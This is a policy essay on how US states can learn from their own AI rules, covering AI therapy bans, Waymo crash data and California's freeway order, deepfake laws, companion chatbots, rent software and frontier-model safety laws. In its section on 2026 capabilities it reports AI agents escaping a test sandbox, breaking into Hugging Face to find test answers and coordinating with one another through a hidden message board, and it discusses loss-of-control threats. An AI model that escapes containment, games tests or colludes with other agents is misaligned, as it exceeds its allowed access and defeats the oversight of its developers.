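Illinois bans AI therapy, so it can learn very little about how well such therapy works. The states that still allow it are running the riskier trial, with Illinois as their comparison group. Illinois can find out whether people instead see a human therapist, go without help, or confide in a general-purpose chatbot that isn't presented as a therapist. If most of them choose the chatbot, the ban will have replaced products designed for therapy with products that weren't.

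Existing data are poorly suited to this question. Illinois has licensing complaints, hospital records and death certificates, but these don't routinely show whether a patient had used an AI system. The effect on the whole population would also be small. Suppose a state has 1,500 suicides a year, 2 percent of them among people who would use a therapy app if it were legal, and a ban changes the risk in that group by a quarter. The total would change by seven or eight deaths, while the typical variation from chance alone is about 39. It would be much more informative to survey people seeking help in several states, starting before a ban.

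Another option is a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes rules for a firm for a limited time under supervision. The Cato Institute prefers sandboxes and pilot programs to broad new rules, and points to Utah, where an AI law lets developers seek targeted relief from regulation. For therapy, a state could let a firm treat a limited number of volunteers while the regulator tracked how they did. The results might not apply to people who find an app on their own. But the state would at least know who used the product and what happened to them, which it can't learn if it bans the product or lets anyone sell it without keeping records.

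### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest case for state experiments. A car can only hit people near it, so if a state wrongly allows driverless cars, most of the victims will be in that state. Some of the harm is permanent, but the state can take the cars off the road before more people are hurt. Crashes are also common, and companies have to report them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars for public use. Thirty-six companies have a permit to test with a driver, according to the California State Assembly, but only six have received a permit to test without a driver. Cruise, once a rival of the robotaxi company Waymo, lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026),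 controls passenger service. In August 2026, it approved a request Waymo had made that January to expand its service in the state.

Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report any crash that causes death, injury or property damage. The federal road safety agency began requiring similar reports nationally in 2021. The California DMV also collects annual reports on how often a safety driver had to take over during testing. This testing covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

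Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the largest comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Serious injury crashes were 95 percent less frequent. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

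The human figure is an estimate, which Waymo's researchers built in three steps:

1. They took police crash records and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city.
3. They raised the injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to police.

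The third step favors Waymo, but it accounts for little of the result. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

Waymo sells the rides, so it benefits from a good safety record. But it bases its safety analysis on crash reports it must file with the federal government, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the work. It describes its methods in journal articles, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers the first 56.7 million miles.

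The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has a different interest because insurers, who pay for crashes, fund it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 by hand and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. Their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

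| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human estimate | Difference, by Waymo's count | Difference for all police-reportable crashes, by IIHS's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| All areas studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

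IIHS had few miles of data from Austin, where Waymo began limited service only in 2024. The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain, though the two counts cover different years and IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. Waymo's adjustment for where its cars drive may also raise its estimate for human drivers in a dense city.

These figures compare Waymo with human drivers, so they don't show whether California's rules work better than Arizona's. Arizona regulates driverless cars more lightly, and Waymo's injury crash rate is lower in Phoenix than in either Californian city, but so is the rate for human drivers. Any software improvement that California's regulators demand from Waymo probably reaches Phoenix too, which would hide the benefit of the stricter rules.

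The harm from delaying driverless cars is easier to estimate. By Waymo's figures, each million miles that its cars drive in place of people prevents about three injury crashes. At that rate, a permit decision that delays 10 million such miles leads to about 30 more injury crashes. The true number would be lower, because robotaxis drive some of their miles empty and some riders would otherwise have taken a bus. To judge its permit process, a state could weigh the additional crashes against the faults its regulators found during the delay.

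Regulators can't calculate crash rates for most other companies, because firms have to report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and could not tell whether that was many or few. Teoh and his co-authors also warn that reading every report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. A state could fix much of this by making mileage reports a condition of every permit.

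### California's freeway order

Waymo's safety figures leave out freeways, which account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In May 2026, the company paused freeway rides to improve its software (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). In June, it told federal regulators about more than a dozen incidents in which its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones. It resumed freeway rides later that year.

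On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the DMV found that Waymo's freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

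The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Riders in Arizona, Florida and Texas lost a service because of events in California, and other drivers there avoided whatever risk the cars posed, without officials in those states having to make a decision.

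The earlier model of a firm's costs doesn't explain this. Waymo can tell which state each car is in and already decides area by area whether to offer freeway rides, so a separate policy for California would have cost very little. But the order drew attention to a fault the cars probably had in every state. If one of them had hit a road crew in Phoenix the following week, Waymo would have had to explain to a jury why it had stopped the service only where a regulator required it to.

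It is hard to tell how much the order and the incidents each contributed to the national pause. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May without a state ban. In November the rides stopped nationally only after the DMV acted, which suggests that the order made a difference.

On the third test, a state's control over driverless cars depends on what it orders. A decision about which neighborhoods the cars may serve stays local, but a finding that they can't recognize a closed road is useful wherever they drive, and a careful company will act on it everywhere. Waymo's pause was probably good for people in Phoenix, but it meant researchers could no longer compare states with and without a freeway ban. They lost little, because nobody should keep a dangerous service running to see how often it goes wrong. They can test the repaired software on freeways with a trained driver ready to take over, as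 Waymo was still doing during the pause.

### When the state runs the system

A state has the most control over an experiment when it uses the AI itself. If its benefits agency buys software to check applications, the state chooses the system, decides which cases it handles and keeps the records. Any harm falls mostly on the state's own residents, and no company has to decide whether to follow the state's rule nationwide.

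*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares thirty uses of AI by federal, state and city governments. It finds that state systems often both help people get services and help decide who is eligible, especially in welfare and public health. A mistake there can take away a family's food or medical benefits. Even if the state repays the benefits later, it can't undo an eviction that happened while the family waited.

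A state could test such a system more rigorously than it could test any law on private companies. It could randomly assign half of new applications to caseworkers who use the software and half to caseworkers who don't. Senior staff would then recheck a sample from each group without knowing which group each case came from. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so the state wouldn't need to find a similar state for comparison. If the software led to more wrongful refusals, the agency could turn it off and reopen the affected cases.

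Michigan showed the value of such records, but only after the damage was done. In 2013 its unemployment agency began using an automated system to accuse people of fraud. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the accusations that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93 percent were wrong. New York's students couldn't calculate a similar figure for hiring software because they had no access to employers' files, whereas the Michigan agency had its own files all along. If it had checked a few hundred cases in the first month, it could have spared most of those people from being falsely accused.

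States often don't check the AI systems they use themselves. New York's Comptroller examined how several state agencies use AI and found that none had regularly audited its systems for accuracy, bias or reliability, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*. BABL AI sells such audits, but the finding is the Comptroller's. One agency wasn't sure whether the state's AI policy covered its AI companion for older people. The motor vehicles department had its own AI rules but exempted its facial recognition system from them. New York City has relied on agencies to report which AI tools they use, as City & State New York (2026) noted in August. These agencies had much the same freedom as the employers under Local Law 144, even though the government could have inspected its own records at any time.

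Policing software is harder to evaluate than benefits software because it can change the records used to judge it. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 burglaries a year, and police normally record 30 in each. Software then sends extra patrols to one of them, and officers there record 50. The software seems to have picked the right neighborhood, and if its developers retrain it on the new records, it will send even more patrols there. A survey asking residents about crimes against them, including unreported ones, would give a count that doesn't depend on where officers went.

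## Deepfakes, companion chatbots and other products sold nationwide

Unlike insurers and robotaxi companies, the companies behind chatbots and image generators usually don't need a state's permission to operate. They offer much the same product in every state. When a product harms someone, the victim is often one person in one place, so a state has good reason to act. But the state may be unable to take action against whoever caused the harm, and a change it forces on the company may also affect users in other states.

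| Product | What a state can contain | What crosses state lines |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Which tools people there can use | The images, and tools that ignore the law |
| Companion chatbots | Features for users there, if the company keeps a separate version | Safety changes that a company makes once for everyone |
| Election deepfakes | Harm to voters in a state or local race | The people who make and post them, and the results of federal races |
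| Rent-setting software | Rents on buildings in the state | The software itself |

### Sexual deepfakes: punishing people

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video of a real person naked or in a sexual act. "Nudification" apps make one from an ordinary photograph within minutes. The victim is one person, but the images can keep spreading.

Most states began by punishing the people who make or share sexual deepfakes. By June 2026, 48 states had laws against sexual deepfakes, AI-generated child sexual abuse images or both, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology* (2026). *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) found that only five of the 63 state laws on sexual deepfakes it reviewed explicitly target technology companies or their tools. California and New York put duties on the sites where the images appear, while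 Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas deal with the tools that make them.

Even laws aimed at tools differ in what they cover. Tennessee bans tools designed for making such images. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a developer if somebody used its tool to make them and the tool lacked reasonable safeguards. Tennessee's law probably wouldn't cover a general image generator, since nobody designed it to undress people, but Arkansas's could.

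A law against individuals mostly affects only the state that passes it. If Ohio prosecutes a man for making fake nudes of a coworker, nothing changes for anyone in Indiana. But Ohio has to identify him and get him into its courts, and more than half of victims don't know who targeted them, according to testimony cited in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Convictions are also a poor measure of whether the law works, because a state with more of them may have more offenders or better detectives.

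### Minnesota's ban on the tools

Minnesota went further in May 2026 and became the first state to ban nudification tools outright. Three women had told legislators that a man they trusted had used the technology on them and dozens of others. Only one legislator voted against the bill, HF 1606.

The law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from nudifying a picture of an identifiable person for a user, or letting users do it themselves. It exempts services that require substantial human skill, which the state interprets as including Photoshop. The state can impose penalties, and victims can sue for up to three times their losses. Ding and her co-authors note that the law covers the apps and websites people use but not the underlying models.

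Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, a court can hear a victim's suit if either the victim or the company is in Minnesota. This clause, which has had little attention, doesn't mention where the user was. If courts read it literally, a woman in Duluth could sue over an image that somebody made in Iowa. A company that switched off the feature only for users in Minnesota, as xAI said it did with Grok, could still be sued. The safest response would be to switch it off everywhere, which could leave no states where the feature is still available to compare with Minnesota.

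### X.AI v. Ellison

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment. It said the law would cover harmless pictures, such as shirtless men, and would punish providers even when they had safeguards in place. xAI calculated that a business whose users generated 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, TechSpot reported. Some critics of the company agreed with it about the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, thought nudification apps deserved social shunning but called the statute "ridiculously overbroad."

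The state replied that it was restricting what a tool does, not what anyone says. It compared laws against sharing the images to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. It also cited a study's estimate that Grok's new image-editing feature had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4, on these grounds:

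- **Delay.** xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill. Frank wrote that this "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm," in a passage quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).
- **No imminent loss.** xAI had not shown that it was likely to lose money or face penalties soon. It had already changed Grok for Minnesotans, which Ticong describes as a further problem for its request.
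- **Balance of harms.** The harm to the public from pausing the law outweighed the harm to xAI from leaving it in force.

AI Challenge Watch notes that Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case. He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction that stops enforcement while the appeal continues. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The judges may have disagreed with Frank about the delay, or they may think the law probably violates the First Amendment. Legislators in other states who want to copy it can't tell which.

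### What Minnesota could have measured

The rise in blocked requests that xAI reported from Minnesota mainly reflects how strict its filter was and doesn't show whether fewer Minnesotans became victims.

Suppose that people in Minnesota make 70 of every 100 fake nudes of Minnesotans, and people elsewhere make the other 30. Even if the ban makes every mainstream tool refuse, half of the local offenders might switch to a tool that ignores the law. That would leave 35 images made in Minnesota and 30 made elsewhere, or 65 of the original 100.

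People have plenty of tools to switch to. Ding and her co-authors cite a 2026 count of 55 nudification apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's, though both companies removed dozens after press coverage. Users can also have several ways to reach a single company's product. In January 2026, xAI limited image editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. PBS reported that the Associated Press found free users could still edit images with a button on X and on Grok's website and app.

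Researchers could send the same requests to many tools from Minnesota and from Wisconsin, using photographs of consenting adults. This would show which companies obeyed the law and where. To learn about victims, the state would need to survey students and adults in both states, starting before the law took effect. Even then, the surveys would miss many victims who did not know that someone had made an image of them.

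### A federal law that followed the states

Many states had made sexual deepfakes a crime before the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can report platforms that don't comply.

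Removal suits a national rule because no state can contain the distribution of these images. An Oregon rule does little for a woman there if the image is on a site with no presence in the state, and a platform should not need fifty removal procedures. Congress did not regulate the tools that make the images, and Minnesota banned them a year later. The national rule on distribution therefore left room for states to try their own rules on creation.

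Congress could borrow the states' ideas but had little evidence about their results, because many of the state laws were only a year or two old. The national rule also ended any chance to compare states with and without a 48-hour deadline. Regulators can still measure how long each platform takes to remove an image and how often the same image reappears.

### Companion chatbots and minors

Several families have sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides. One of the first cases concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died in 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI. The company denied liability. In 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed and treated the app as a product, which allowed claims of defective design.

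The two laws that most later ones build on are California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, and a New York law in force since November 2025:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell users that the chatbot is AI if they could reasonably mistake it for a person | Tell all users at the start and every three hours |
| Self-harm | Have a protocol, including referral to crisis services, and publish it | Have a protocol, including referral to crisis services |
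| Known minors | Remind them every three hours to take a break, and limit sexual content | No separate rules |
| Age limit | None | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California's legislators also passed a much stricter bill in 2025, AB 1064. It would have kept from minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might amount to a complete ban for minors. Utah took a narrower approach the same year, setting disclosure and privacy rules only for mental health chatbots.

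Companies could apply most of these duties state by state, since they can estimate where a user is. Whether they do depends on the cost. If showing a break reminder to every American user costs a company $200,000 a year, and maintaining a separate version for California costs $1 million, the company will show the reminder everywhere. An age limit, however, loses customers. If a nationwide limit would reduce profit by $50 million, and California has 12 percent of the market, the company will apply the limit only in California. It will lose $6 million in profit there and pay $1 million for the separate version, but keep its teenage users in other states.

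The cheapest protections are therefore the most likely to spread and the hardest to evaluate by comparing states. Fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to make changes nationwide, as it may have done when Waymo paused its freeway rides across the country.

Lawsuits and publicity can lead companies to adopt even an expensive protection nationwide. In November 2025, before SB 243 took effect, Character.AI barred users under 18 in every state from open-ended conversations with its characters, though no state law required this. Researchers who later compare California with Nevada may find no difference on that platform, but they would be wrong to conclude that age limits don't matter.

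### What to measure

Suicides are too rare to show the effect of one state's chatbot law, or of Illinois's ban on AI therapy. Warning signs are far more common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that came to about 1.2 million people a week.

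Researchers can easily test whether a chatbot responds well to such a message. They could hold 200 scripted conversations from a state with a self-harm law and 200 from a state without one. If the chatbot refers the user to a crisis service in 90 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second, the gap is about 2.8 standard errors. They could run the test in a week and repeat it whenever the company changes its model. They would still not know how many real users called the crisis line or whether the call helped.

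From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That number will be hard to interpret on its own, because a company that reports very few referrals may have users who are mostly well, or software that fails to notice when they aren't. The state would learn more if companies also had to give a random sample of conversations, stripped of names, to outside researchers who could count the missed warnings.

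### When the harm is a death

A death cannot be undone, but the company can change the product for the next user the same day. States can therefore learn from experience with these products, though more people may die if states wait for conclusive evidence.

Suppose a crisis-referral rule has a 50% chance of preventing four deaths a year and otherwise does nothing, and a conclusive study would take five years. Waiting for the study would mean ten more deaths on average (0.5 × 4 × 5). Since the rule costs companies little and a legislature can repeal it if it proves useless, waiting would be hard to justify.

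The case for acting before there is good evidence is much weaker for an age limit. It might protect teenagers from a product that harms them. It might also cut off some who find the product helpful, or lead them to use an open model on a home computer with no safeguards. If a limit were as likely to cause four deaths a year as to prevent four, its expected benefit would be zero. Learning which it does would then matter more than passing the law quickly, and a state that passed it anyway should at least survey teenagers beforehand.

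Researchers can also learn without leaving anyone unprotected. A company could show every user in crisis a referral but randomly vary its wording, or offer half of them a direct connection to a counselor, and count how many accept help.

### Election deepfakes

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The political consultant behind the calls was based in New Orleans. New Hampshire put him on trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2025. Federal regulators fined him $6 million.

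The harm from a deepfake in a governor's race falls mostly on the state holding the election, while a deepfake that changes the result of a Senate race affects the whole country. In both cases the damage is hard to undo, because states almost never rerun an election, even if they can correct the false story the next morning.

Courts have been skeptical of laws against election deepfakes, though Minnesota has kept one. Its 2023 law makes it a crime to share certain deepfakes within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to block the law while a lawsuit continues, because the state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Frank cited the earlier stages of that case when he first denied xAI an injunction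 because it had waited nearly three months. The Eighth Circuit granted xAI the injunction anyway, so a short delay may matter much less to that court than a long one.

The February decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional. California fared worse in August 2025, when a federal judge struck down its ban on people distributing deceptive election content, citing free speech. He also blocked a separate law requiring large platforms to remove such content, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

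Many states require labels on political ads instead, which are easier to defend in court and to test. In 2024, Brennen and colleagues showed people political ads with the labels that Florida and Michigan require, an experiment that needed neither an election nor a comparison state. The labels lowered people's opinion of the candidate who ran the ad, even when the use of AI was harmless. The rule may therefore hurt honest campaigns that follow it, while anonymous pranksters ignore it.

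Broader labeling laws would require developers to label AI-generated content. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) studied 43 bills and laws on the subject, only seven of which had passed. They found important gaps between what legislators asked for and what the technology can do. They also doubt that companies will add labels without outside pressure, since labels may put off customers. A mark that a developer builds into its model would appear on images in every state.

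### Rents and prices

Rent-setting software does better on the four tests than anything else in this group, because an apartment can't move. Software from RealPage, the best-known supplier, recommends rents to landlords and has used private data from their competitors. The Justice Department and several states sued in 2024, arguing that this let landlords avoid competing with one another. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that year that pricing algorithms cost tenants in affected apartments an average of $70 a month. Economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated about $25. A landlord could repay either amount, though repayment comes too late for a tenant who has already had to move.

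In December 2025, New York banned the use of such software to set rents. RealPage can stop serving buildings there and continue elsewhere, and researchers can compare rents for thousands of apartments on both sides of the state line. But in November, RealPage had agreed to a proposed federal settlement that would limit its use of competitors' data nationwide. If the settlement lowers rents everywhere, the difference in rents between New York and its neighbors will understate what the ban would have achieved on its own. RealPage has also sued New York, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech.

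Another New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A federal judge rejected a retail trade group's free speech challenge to the law in October 2025. Online stores can limit the notice to New Yorkers, so it should be possible to find out whether shoppers react to it or whether stores stop personalizing prices to avoid showing it.

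### Why the point of regulation matters

A law on fake images can apply to the person who makes them, the company that offers the tool, or the developer of the underlying model. The harm is the same in each case, but how far the law's effects spread depends greatly on which of them it covers.

| Whom the law binds | Does the effect stay in the state? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user who makes or shares the image | Yes | The state often can't find him |
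| The deployer that offers the app or chatbot | Yes, if it keeps a separate version for the state | Users can switch to a service that ignores the law |
| The developer that trains the model | Rarely | Anyone who already has the weights can keep using them |

Open models show why a law on developers is hard to contain. Ding and her co-authors cite a count of almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes, most of them sexual. When the hosting site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users reposted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Fining the original developer would affect future releases everywhere but not those copies.

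States could also target the companies that supply these tools with hosting, logins or payments. One audit of 85 nudification websites found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided services to 62 of them. Mr. DeepFakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. Pressure on such companies can work quickly, but a site that loses its host goes offline in every state at once.

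A state that wants to learn from its policy should usually find the deployer the best company to regulate, because the deployer knows roughly where its users are, can change its product for one state, and has records of what happened. A state that mainly wants to protect as many people as possible may prefer to regulate the developer, but its rule will then affect people in other states too.

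## Catastrophic risks from the most capable models

Someone who wants to start an epidemic with a model's help will ignore any licensing requirement, and the victims can do little to protect themselves. States that legislate on such dangers therefore regulate the developer, and rules on developers are the hardest to confine to one state. The harms are also hard to contain, undo or count.

State laws on frontier models mainly concern three dangers: a biological attack planned with a model's help, a large cyberattack, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the people responsible for it and they can't stop it.

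### How the three dangers do on the four tests

A contagious disease spreads across state lines, whichever state's law failed to prevent it. The United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19 in January 2020, and by March 17 every state had one. A vaccine can slow an epidemic but can't reverse the deaths that have already happened. Some biological attacks are more limited because the disease rarely passes from one person to another. Anthrax is one such disease, and the letters that carried it through the US mail in 2001 killed five people without starting an epidemic. Even so, those deaths were spread across Florida, New York, Connecticut and the Washington area.

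A cyberattack can spread faster than a disease. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, aimed at Ukraine, reached companies around the world within hours. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion. Victims could rebuild most of their computers, so the harm was global but largely repairable.

The damage from a regional cyberattack can be limited and repairable. In August 2019, an attacker locked the computers of more than 20 Texas local governments through a technology supplier they shared. The state organized the recovery and said it knew of no victim that had paid the ransom. Similar attacks on hospitals can delay treatment and cause deaths, but a state can still learn what went wrong and change its rules before the next attack.

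States can also run good experiments on how potential targets defend themselves. Suppose Texas requires hospitals to keep backups that an attacker can't reach over a network, and Oklahoma doesn't. Researchers could compare how long hospitals in each state take to restore their records after ordinary ransomware attacks, which are common. The rule would change little outside Texas, and the results should apply to attacks by AI systems to the extent that those systems use similar methods.

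Loss of control is the hardest of the three risks to classify. An AI system with internet access can do damage wherever it finds a vulnerable computer. The harm may be modest and repairable if the developer can still shut the system down, but there may be no way to stop it once it has copied itself to computers the developer doesn't control.

On the third test, a developer that trains one model for the whole country can't confine its safety work to California. Three states now have laws on frontier developers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says these laws have in effect set a national compliance standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. On the fourth test, disasters are too rare to count, as in the earlier example of a one-in-50-year event.

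| Danger | Harm contained | Harm reversible | Effect of a law on developers contained | Effect of that law measurable in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious biological attack | No | No | No | No |
| Global cyberattack | No | Partly | No | No |
| Regional cyberattack | Mostly | Mostly | No, though a law on local defenders would be | Unlikely, though a law on local defenders would be |
| Loss of control | No | Only while people can shut the system down | No | No for disasters, possibly for near misses |

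### What the models could do in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had turned off the usual safeguards and confined the models to an environment without internet access, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in that environment, then broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. The intrusion lasted several days before Hugging Face noticed it, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

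The models were also working together. OpenAI's researchers later disclosed that agents in separate tests had been leaving one another messages since May, according to the Center for AI Safety. About 1,200 OpenAI agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reported. The Center for AI Safety also reported that Anthropic's agents had broken into outside companies from internal test environments.

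Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) pointed out that the researchers had deliberately turned off the safeguards. The incident is therefore mainly evidence about whether developers can contain these models during testing, before most state rules on deployment apply. It is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with them.

In August, OpenAI said its next model, Astra, had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber risk, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger, Fortune (2026) reported. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, announced on December 1 that GPT-6 Astra and its successor had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a well-guarded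 network might be harder to take over. But the network had no deliberately planted way in, and until April no model had taken over even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

The evidence on biology is less clear. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as reaching the company's threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November, the company judged that its newer Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold for novel ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Those models are now well over a year old, and the trial doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a current one.

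Legislators can point to an actual attack when they regulate cyber risk, but for biological risk they have to rely on laboratory tests and developers' judgments. They can't wait for a real attack to confirm the danger.

### What the state laws require

California Governor Newsom signed the first of the three laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on September 29, 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's RAISE Act was originally a different law, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which the governor signed in March 2026, amended it to be very close to California's. Illinois followed in July.

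All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York count later fine-tuning toward that total. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

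- Give expert-level help in creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

Read literally, this excludes a cyberattack in which criminals closely supervise the model, even if the attack shuts down hospitals across the country. The biological clause has no such limit, so it covers an attacker who directs the model at every step.

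Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they look for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and protect unreleased weights. In California and New York they must also send the state, normally every three months, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The laws differ mainly in timing, penalties and audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois version.

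| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
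| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold. It gives the company some reason to file its documents but very little reason to hold back a profitable model.

California and New York can both defer to the federal government on incident reports. If a federal law, rule or guidance document sets a substantially equivalent or stricter reporting standard, the state agency can designate it. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard then satisfies the state's reporting rule. If that developer violates the federal standard, it also violates state law. New York also requires a copy of each federal report. The duty to publish a framework has no similar clause, so it would remain unless Congress preempted it.

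California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco can't try its own rule on the developers based there.

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed a second law, SB 813, on AI auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations," or auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that met the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

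### Whether a state can learn which rule prevents a catastrophe

People defend these laws with three claims that need very different evidence:

- A state can find out by trial which rule prevents a catastrophe.
- A state can find out whether a duty to report incidents or undergo audits is workable and produces useful information.
- A state should act because developers are within its reach and Congress hasn't acted.

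The claim about prevention is weak. If California has no catastrophe in the next ten years, Nevada probably won't either, because the same developers will have followed the same procedures in both states. If a catastrophe happens, it will probably hurt people in both. Neither outcome would separate the effect of SB 53 from luck or from what developers would have done anyway.

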